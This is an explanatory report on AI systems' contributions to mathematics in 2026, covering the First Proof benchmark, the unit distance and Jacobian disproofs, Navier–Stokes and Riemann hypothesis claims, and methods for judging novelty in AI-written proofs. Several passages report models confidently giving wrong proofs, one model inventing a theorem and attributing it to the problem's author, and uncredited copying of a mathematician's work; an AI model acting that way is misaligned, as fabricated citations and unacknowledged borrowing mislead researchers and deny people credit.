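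Nobody knows yet whether it is. Pagel still called it a candidate on 30 November, and no independent physicist seems to have published an assessment since. Physicists can check fairly soon whether the mathematics is consistent and whether the theory agrees with general relativity and quantum theory where those are known to work. Confirming it by experiment would be much harder, because physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to be far too small for current instruments to detect. String theory still has no such confirmation after decades of work.

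### The cost of checking

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models had designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates of over 20% for both models, though rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic considers 10 to 15% typical for the field. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Even with such a clear test, this step still takes weeks, however quickly the software works.

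New results are easier to evaluate in mathematics than in other fields. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without any experiment, and a correct proof that settles a well-known open problem is very likely to be new. In other fields, someone has to check separately whether an idea works and whether it is new. Testing the idea may take months of experiments, and discovering that it isn't new takes an expert who happens to know the right earlier paper.

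Expert review is quicker than either, but it can miss mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where research is hard to supervise, AI systems could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The paper is about AI safety research, but reviewers in the 2024 trial faced a similar difficulty when judging methods that nobody had tried.

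AI systems can produce research ideas much faster than people can test them. Researchers spent about 4,400 hours carrying out the 43 ideas in the 2025 trial. At that pace, one person working full time would need about ten years to test the 200 distinct ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on a single topic. Scientists therefore have to choose which ideas to test mostly by how they look on paper, so a good new idea that looks unpromising may never be tested.

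## Open mathematical problems solved with AI

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Weil deleted his post.

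Thirteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Such claims still raise the same questions as Weil's: whether the problem was really open, whether the proof is correct, and how much of the work people did. With Lean, correctness can now be the quickest of these to settle.

### What a Lean check shows

A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the theorem and then gives every step needed to derive it. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in two versions.

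The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is easier to prove. When OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten open problems in August 2026, a mathematician still had to compare each formal statement with the original problem. A Lean check doesn't show whether an accompanying paper contains the same argument, whether somebody had already solved the problem, or who had the ideas.

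### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have found but not published. A model can't have read the solutions, and the organisers know that each problem has one.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems, and nobody officially graded the answers. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI believed that six of its attempts were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of several attempts.

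The organisers ran the next round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems from their own research that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages.
2. They tried the problems on leading models, using a service that kept no copy. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
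3. Each AI system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.
4. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. A third round followed in October, with new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. This time the organisers gave negative marks for wrong answers, so that leaving a problem blank scored better than answering it wrongly.

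| System | Solved in June | Solved in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness using several models | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 | |
| MerLean, an academic harness | | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | | 3 |
| Momus, an academic harness | 1 | |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | | 0 |

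ProofCouncil also lost one problem to a technical fault in June, which is probably why *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven. The October scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which notes that Siege declined to answer five problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the marking changed. Still, the improvement came with lower costs. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's bill fell from $3,200 to $1,888 and that of OpenAI's model from $117 to $36.

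The June solutions varied widely in how much they relied on earlier work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a question he had answered in a recent paper, about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof, and some copied his labels without crediting him. On a problem about random equations that had taken its contributors four to five weeks, ProofCouncil used a different method from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. On a geometry problem that no system solved, GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

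All four systems solved a problem from Sucharit Sarkar. He had said beforehand that its novelty lay in the definition of the object it concerned, and he thought the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once someone understood the definition. The question included that definition. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can do it.

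### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four neighbours one unit away, which makes about two pairs per point because each pair uses two points. A finer grid gives more pairs per point. If the spacing is 1/5, points five steps apart along a row are one unit apart, and so are points three steps across and four steps up, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 others one unit away, or about six pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36, or about 18 pairs per point.

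By suiting the spacing to *n*, Erdős obtained at least

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed *δ* above zero, however small, the maximum should be less than *n*^(1 + *δ*) once *n* is large enough. The best limit anyone had proved was much higher, at about *n*^(4/3), but ScienceAlert reports a general feeling among mathematicians that Erdős was probably right.

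In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. The model's construction generalises the grid. We can treat each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *bi* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Distances repeat in the grid because some primes split into factors in this system, as in 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and the factors combine in several ways. Algebraic number theory studies larger systems of this kind, in which a prime can split into many more factors. Each way of combining them can give another direction in which two points lie one unit apart.

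Larger systems also need more points, which could have cancelled the gain. The model avoided this by using results from the 1960s that guarantee infinitely many number systems in which the gain and the number of points stay in proportion on a logarithmic scale. The number of unit distances per point then grows like a fixed power of *n*. So for some fixed *δ* above zero, there are infinitely many values of *n* for which *n* points can form at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs at unit distance, which Erdős had thought impossible.

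Within days, the mathematician Will Sawin used the same reasoning to get a better result. Even his version reportedly beats the grid only from about 10^2,000,000 points, so trying small arrangements on a computer, which would have helped with the Olympiad tiling problem, could not have revealed this pattern.

People had a small role, choosing the problem and writing the prompt. OpenAI published the prompt with an account of the model's reasoning. ScienceAlert describes the result as the first major open problem solved by AI with minimal human intervention after the prompt. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended publishing it "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt, also a mathematician, called it "the first result produced autonomously by an AI that I find interesting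 in itself".

Gowers made his remarks in an article that OpenAI published, but Sawin's improvement is further evidence that experts could follow the argument and found it sound. Gowers also noted that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, another statement that most experts had believed. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length, such as (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial rule, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes the first. According to the conjecture, every polynomial rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number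 everywhere can be undone by another polynomial rule.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof. Mathematicians already knew that any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. Given an explicit rule and two such points, a computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that both points go to the same place. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, count the disproof among the results that established AI's ability to settle difficult conjectures. Pagel also lists it among the problems solved with AI. But checking the counterexample doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed.

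### Two claims about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called blow-up. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

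On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution in which blow-up occurs, with a written paper and a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported that the two didn't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check supports only the proof in the code, and people still have to verify the written proof.

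Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. On 20 November they announced a stronger result, in which blow-up happens without an external force on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem also accepts blow-up under a smooth external force, so OpenAI's weaker result could still qualify for the prize. On 30 November Pagel still described both results as claims.

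Pagel compares these AI systems to a research team. They propose a strategy, divide the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one. Many attempts run in parallel while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. The human mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Buckmaster had studied fluid equations for years, so his and Alpöge's project had expert guidance that the unit distance model apparently lacked.

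### OpenAI's October releases

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Understanding AI puts the number of manuscripts at 706 and says that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the results included claimed proofs of two cases of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

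The quality of so many results is hard to judge. Pagel says that just under half came with Lean proofs and that people find most of the manuscripts unintelligible. When OpenAI released the results, it warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. The mathematician David Manderscheid reports in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that OpenAI has since retracted some because of mistakes, but he doesn't say how many. The number of retractions would probably understate the errors anyway, because mathematicians can't easily find mistakes in papers they can't follow.

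OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any program can solve certain problems. The third concerns another Millennium Prize Problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists mathematically, but other experts cannot check the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

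Mathematicians have made much more progress with AI-assisted work on the Komlós conjecture. The conjecture concerns collections of vectors (lists of coordinates, which can be pictured as arrows), each of length at most 1. It states that by adding some vectors and subtracting the others, one can always keep every coordinate of the total within a fixed limit, however many vectors or dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the work that followed the first proof, which was very technical and gave a limit of about 7.5. A further AI-assisted proof lowered the limit to about 6.9. Mathematicians then simplified the original argument, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary one. Most of the October manuscripts lack this kind of confirmation from several different proofs that are short enough for people to read.

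### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line.

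The positions of these zeros determine how closely a simple formula can count the prime numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never becomes much larger than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is a million in this case. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros, but no such calculation can cover them all.

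In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had produced only a smaller new result about the zeros. On 6 October, OpenAI claimed a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Alpöge began his main effort with Claude the same day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He dates the breakthrough to 15 November and announced the proof on 20 November.

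Alpöge says he chose which approaches to pursue over about six weeks, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and "far outpaced" him near the end. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), one of Claude's suggestions was about how long to make a chain of theta lifts, which transfer certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

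The evidence that the proof is correct doesn't depend on his word. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and on 21 November two independent organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed a joint statement certifying the proof. The checks covered the main ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

- *The wrong statement.* Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that version the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's proof.
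- *Hidden assumptions.* Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- *A faulty checker.* Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
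- *Malicious code.* The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code from the original files.

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof could be wrong only through a very unlikely coincidence of bugs. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Sutherland's checks confirmed it for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family closely related to the zeta function, but not in its broadest forms.

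The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and by early December the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

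Nobody yet understands the whole argument, and Alpöge has not published a readable version. Journalists often report that it would run to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about that number, so the figure may be unreliable.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still checking his 900-page draft. If it is correct, a person reached the same result independently at about the same time.

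### Counting the successes and the failures

Pagel counted how many famous open problems mathematicians solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 they solved about three a year, none with any stated use of AI. In 2026 there were 13 claimed solutions, all involving AI.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the count is rough. With Claude's help, Pagel compiled it from Wikipedia's page on unsolved problems, so it depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous and when they update the page. Three of the 13 weren't on the page yet. The total includes confirmed proofs, claims experts are still checking, and the candidate theory of quantum gravity, which isn't a mathematical proof.

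No famous problem was solved without AI during the year. If people had kept solving about three a year at random times, the chance of a year with none would have been only about 5%. AI systems may have solved some problems before people could, or mathematicians may now use AI so routinely that they produce few important results without it. In the second case, some of the 13 might have been solved anyway, and the label "with AI" is little evidence of who had the main idea.

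Lists of successes also leave out the failures. If, for example, OpenAI's model had tried 4,000 problems to produce the 372 families in the October release, it would have succeeded on about 9%, and readers of the 722 manuscripts would see none of the failed attempts. A low success rate would matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether AI can solve a particular problem, though it wouldn't make any of the proofs less correct. How OpenAI chose the problems would also matter, since a company can pick those that suit its model.

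Jenne and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by sampling conjectures at random, one from each of 200 recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them first, then a stronger version of Sol tried the unsolved ones, and a version of GPT-6 Astra tried the rest. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and about 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. If those reviews are correct, this would settle roughly half the sample. Each attempt typically cost between 41 cents and $1.71.

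No expert has checked these answers, and many confident proofs failed in the February round of First Proof. Some of the counterexamples exploited careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture with a network of a single point, a case the conjecture was probably never meant to include. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed review, a model classed about 60% as ones a specialist would routinely try.

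Even so, the sample suggests that AI can settle many ordinary research conjectures, not just a few carefully chosen famous ones. But most of the conjectures in the sample were only months old, and perhaps few people had seriously tried to settle them. A random sample of problems open for at least 20 years would better show how often AI succeeds where mathematicians have repeatedly failed.

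## Whether AI-written proofs contain new ideas

The mathematician Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, said in early 2026 that models had become good at made-up problems, but that he had seen no plausible example of one producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", as The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported in February. He was answering a high school student who had asked whether mathematics would lose some of its magic once machines were better at solving problems, and he said it was quite "safe". He had expressed the same view the year before at a congress in Kazakhstan, according to Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025*. But as one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, he had sometimes been impressed by how well models strung known arguments together.

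Hairer made this remark three months before OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and he doesn't seem to have publicly revised it since. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that in September he signed a statement by 25 Fields Medallists criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. It also reports that OpenAI named him to its new mathematics advisory group, but neither fact shows whether he has changed his mind.

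Other prominent researchers have taken different sides. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called the result an advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, four weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze said that AI had only solved problems and had developed no new theory, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026).

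Knuth and Scholze could both be right, because Hairer's phrase "idea and/or concept" covers two standards. A new idea can be a single unexpected step in a proof, while a new concept is a kind of object or definition that did not exist before. A new theory usually needs several new concepts.

### What experts see in the proofs

The Riemann hypothesis concerns zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the result a colossal shock. He told Hindustan Times that people had already toyed with many of its ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

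He said that, at first glance, the full Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". These could be new ideas or known ideas from fields that specialists in the zeta function rarely use. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said that the proof seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics" and that it was too early to separate theory building from existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what the proof was.

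Theory building means creating the definitions and frameworks that show why results hold. Hindustan Times gives the example of subtracting three from two, which no calculator could do until somebody developed the concept of negative numbers. A proof of a stated result may or may not need new definitions or frameworks.

Experts can judge whether a proof contains new ideas only if they can follow it. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the manuscript wasn't written for humans and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Readers who can't follow the manuscript could miss a new idea in it, so the lack of reported new ideas is weak evidence that there are none.

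The clearest expert judgement against Hairer's remark concerns a less famous result. In the summer of 2026 Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis and failed. It then turned to the easier question of what share of the zeros must lie on Riemann's line. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that at least 40% do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.25%. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work in related areas, said he was less excited by the percentage than by the "new ideas" in the proof, which he thought engaged with the problem more directly.

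When experts find a new idea in an AI-written proof, they still have to work out whether it came from a person or the AI. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge steered the Riemann project towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Much of the credit is his if that simplification turns out to be the decisive idea, but it is mostly Claude's if the decisive idea is in the steps Claude worked out.

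### Xie's catalogue of devices

One alternative to asking experts for first impressions is to go through many proofs in the same way. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) did this for 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release, choosing the most prominent problems. An AI system read each family separately and picked out up to about three devices, such as a lemma or a construction, that might be new. It traced each device through the proof, searched the literature for anything similar and gave one of four grades:

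- *New* means that the search found no precedent for the device, even if all its parts are classical.
- *New combination* means that the ingredients are established, but nobody seems to have combined or applied them in this way.
- *Incremental* means a variation on a known technique.
- *Unclear* means that the comparison didn't support a definite grade.

One device graded new comes from a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970 mathematicians had shown that no such procedure exists, but the same question for fractions remained open. A natural plan was to find an equation involving fractions that picks out exactly the whole numbers. A procedure for fractions would then also solve the whole-number problem, so no procedure for fractions could exist.

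The manuscript reaches this conclusion without finding such an equation. It assumes that a procedure for fractions exists and uses it in two searches run side by side. The first tries whole numbers one after another. The second uses the procedure to run tests that any equation with a whole-number solution must pass. The first search eventually finds a solution if there is one, and otherwise one of the tests eventually fails. One search must therefore stop, which would decide the question for whole numbers, and that is impossible. Running two searches side by side is a standard technique in the theory of computation. The hard part is designing the tests so that every equation without a whole-number solution fails at least one.

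One device graded as a combination comes from a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. The conjecture concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes also defined by such equations. The proof takes a known construction with several inputs, then fixes one input and varies another while keeping a certain quantity nonzero. An established approximation method then brings the result back to rational numbers, as the conjecture requires.

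The quasi-Riemann proof received a mixed grade, a combination "leaning new". In outline, it starts with a sum that carries information about the zeros and multiplies its terms by a family of repeating patterns. A standard transformation and a known symmetry turn this sparse family into a richer one, for which mathematicians had already proved the required estimate. This method fits Keating's description fairly well.

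Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives, which Alexander Grothendieck proposed in the 1960s, or to perfectoid spaces, which Scholze introduced about fifty years later. This only partly supports what Scholze said in October, because Xie looked for devices inside proofs of stated problems, in about a tenth of the release. That method was much better suited to finding clever lemmas than to finding a theory spread over many papers.

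The grades are provisional, as Xie says. "New" means only that the AI system found nothing similar, and for some families it relied partly on its existing knowledge instead of a fresh search. Gupta and Pruthi found that a model can easily miss the source of a copied idea. Newer systems are probably better at finding sources, but every precedent they miss still makes a device look newer than it is. Xie also lists "rediscovery without citation" among the patterns that recur in the release.

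A later review corrected some of the mathematical statements in the catalogue but did not verify the proofs. A proof could therefore contain a new device and still be wrong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error in one invalidated a construction used in the other two.

Xie's grades, including the top two, also don't show whether a device is a new kind of object, which is what it would take to refute Gangloff. A device can be graded new even if all its parts are classical, so a sceptic could accept every grade and still call the whole release recombination.

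### Measuring surprise in Lean proofs

A Lean proof records every earlier result it depends on, which makes it possible to measure how unusual the proof is without asking anybody's opinion. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, does this by comparing a proof with the Mathlib library as it stood before the proof was written:

1. The program lists the earlier results that the proof uses and groups them into families.
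2. It finds the 32 earlier theorems whose statements are most similar and checks which families their proofs used.
3. From these and from wider patterns in the library, it estimates the probability *q* that a proof of such a theorem would use each family.
4. It adds up the surprise of the families that the proof really used, so that the score is Σ *w*(−log *q*), where *w* is the weight given to each family.

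With a weight of 1, a family adds about 0.7 to the score if the program gave it a probability of 1 in 2, and about 6.9 if the probability was 1 in 1,000.

Somani tested the scores on proofs in topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Four topologists saw pairs of proofs and chose the less standard proof in each. Somani later excluded one topologist's answers and compared the scores with the majority choice of the other three. The scores matched the majority choice on 53 of 76 pairs, while random guessing would match about 38. They matched on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest gaps between scores, but only 12 of the 19 with the smallest. The best setup with a language model as the judge matched on 60 of the 76, although a difference of seven pairs could easily be chance.

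A needless detour through exotic mathematics would raise a proof's score, so a high score can reflect clumsiness instead of invention. The more serious problem is that, according to Somani, the program can't detect novelty in definitions or new connections between familiar families. A proof that joined two fields for the first time would score low if each field was already common in proofs of similar theorems. Brian Uzzi and colleagues avoided this second problem in their study of scientific papers by looking at unusual pairs of journals rather than single journals.

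Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, tried a different measure on Claude's August proof about two-thirds of the zeros. They did not test the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their method gives each step in a Lean proof two scores between almost 0 and 1. The first depends on whether an automatic prover can rebuild the step briefly from Mathlib and the steps before it. The second shows how closely the step resembles those in some existing area of the library. The lower of the two scores, *α*, counts as the step's recoverability, and its surprise is −log *α*. The perplexity of the whole proof is then

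exp(weighted average of −log *α*),

with longer steps counting for more. In their setup the lowest possible *α* was 1/501, so the perplexity could not exceed 501.

Claude's proof scored 388. Steps with an *α* of 0.2 or less made up 96% of its weight, a share that Das and Banerjee call the "invention fraction". The name is misleading because, as they acknowledge, the fraction measures what can't be recovered from Mathlib, not the number of new ideas. Of the 2,399 steps, 1,992 had the lowest possible recoverability, but not all of them were new ideas. One of the steps with the maximum surprise was an inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. The prover couldn't find it because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib.

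The first score may also be misleading, because it is defined as 1 − *w*ʙ/*w*, where *w* is the size of the original step and *w*ʙ is the size of the prover's version. When the two are the same size, the score falls to its minimum, as if the prover had failed. A simple step whose proof was already as short as possible could therefore count as a complete surprise.

Anthropic's technical report identifies one inequality as the new ingredient in the argument. The inequality limits how many large eigenvalues a certain kind of matrix can have. (Eigenvalues describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in certain directions.) The method rated this step surprising, which Das and Banerjee treat as independent confirmation, but this is weak evidence because it rated 85% of all the steps surprising. Weighting steps by length creates another difficulty. The inequality has a weight of 150, while a technical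 step about differentiating an integral has a weight of nearly 65 million. If new concepts tend to be short, as Gangloff expects, they will barely affect an average weighted by length.

Searching beyond Mathlib can still miss earlier proofs. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that also searches two collections of more than eight million published theorems each. Porto tested it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had already proved the results. Many of the earlier proofs were too old to be in the collections. The program also didn't always translate theorems into Lean faithfully.

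### An unfamiliar style

A proof can also look original because a model writes differently from people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked models to prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* using only Euclid's definitions, starting assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers compared the results cited in each proof with those cited in Thomas Heath's English edition.

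The similarity of two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number of different citations across both. If one proof cites results A, B and C and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five, so their similarity is 0.4. The three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other but about 0.37 with Heath.

Most of that difference came from how much detail the models gave. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's but cited its steps in more or less detail, for example by naming a definition that Heath left unstated. Another 27% took a different route, and 5% cited exactly the same results. Around 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and other starting points, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up", because the models tended to build an argument from basic materials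 where a person would cite a later theorem that already contained it.

This is evidence of a consistent habit, not of new ideas. The models had almost certainly read many versions of Euclid, and a different proof of a theorem over two thousand years old may itself be centuries old. The comparison also used only one human-written edition. Two human authors working separately might differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the models, so adding several other textbooks would help.

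The habit could still mislead readers of newer proofs. If a model rebuilds a known theorem from its foundations without naming it, a specialist may see pages of strange material and not recognize the theorem. This might partly explain Keating's first impression of "completely different ingredients", but nobody knows whether a style found in elementary geometry also appears in 17 million lines of modern number theory.

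The style of the proofs also varied between models. In Li and colleagues' study, an automated judge classed only 34 of Fable's proofs as taking a different route from Heath's, compared with 161 of Astra's. Experts checked a sample of the judge's classifications of Opus's proofs.

### Whether other people use the ideas

A better test is whether mathematicians use an idea from an AI proof to prove something else. An idea that helps with several problems is valuable whoever first thought of it, while a long-winded proof can look unusual without being useful. Gangloff's criterion, that a new concept's consequences should later vindicate it, is a demanding version of this test.

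So far, the unit distance disproof has led to Sawin's improvement and may have helped with a different problem. In kolaking's *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, Trefor Bazett of the University of Victoria writes that people adapted the disproof's central technique a week later to solve the sum-product conjecture.

That conjecture is about how many different numbers result from adding or multiplying pairs of numbers from a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of two, from 1 to 512, give 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the two counts can't both be low for a large set. If mathematicians settled this with a technique from the unit distance proof, the technique is useful well beyond the problem OpenAI chose. But Bazett's account is second-hand and doesn't name the mathematicians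 or their paper, so the claim needs confirmation.

Claude's August result about the zeros also led to further work, though less directly. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read Claude's proof but gave up after a couple of hours because it was too complicated. He turned to the published papers it drew on and noticed that an extra constraint on the equations would let him avoid much of the difficult mathematics. His simpler proof gives the same 67.25%. He also showed that at most 11% of the zeros can be both off the line and repeated (as *x*² has a repeated zero at 0). Maynard told Live Science that Lamzouri's argument made the subject conceptually clearer.

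It is unclear how much of this counts as using Claude's ideas. Lamzouri says that Claude inspired him, but he abandoned its proof and found his own. He may have benefited mainly from knowing that 67.25% was possible and which papers to combine. That information is valuable, and choosing the right papers is a form of creativity on Koestler's view, but benefiting from it is different from using a tool that Claude made. The November proof that every zero lies on the line has since superseded the 67.25% result, so any lasting value is in the methods.

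Xie offers a more direct case. One of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release proves a limit on what certain simple circuits with only three layers can compute. Xie used a lemma from it to derive a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. Xie's proof is to appear in a separate paper, so other experts will have to check both the lemma and its new use.

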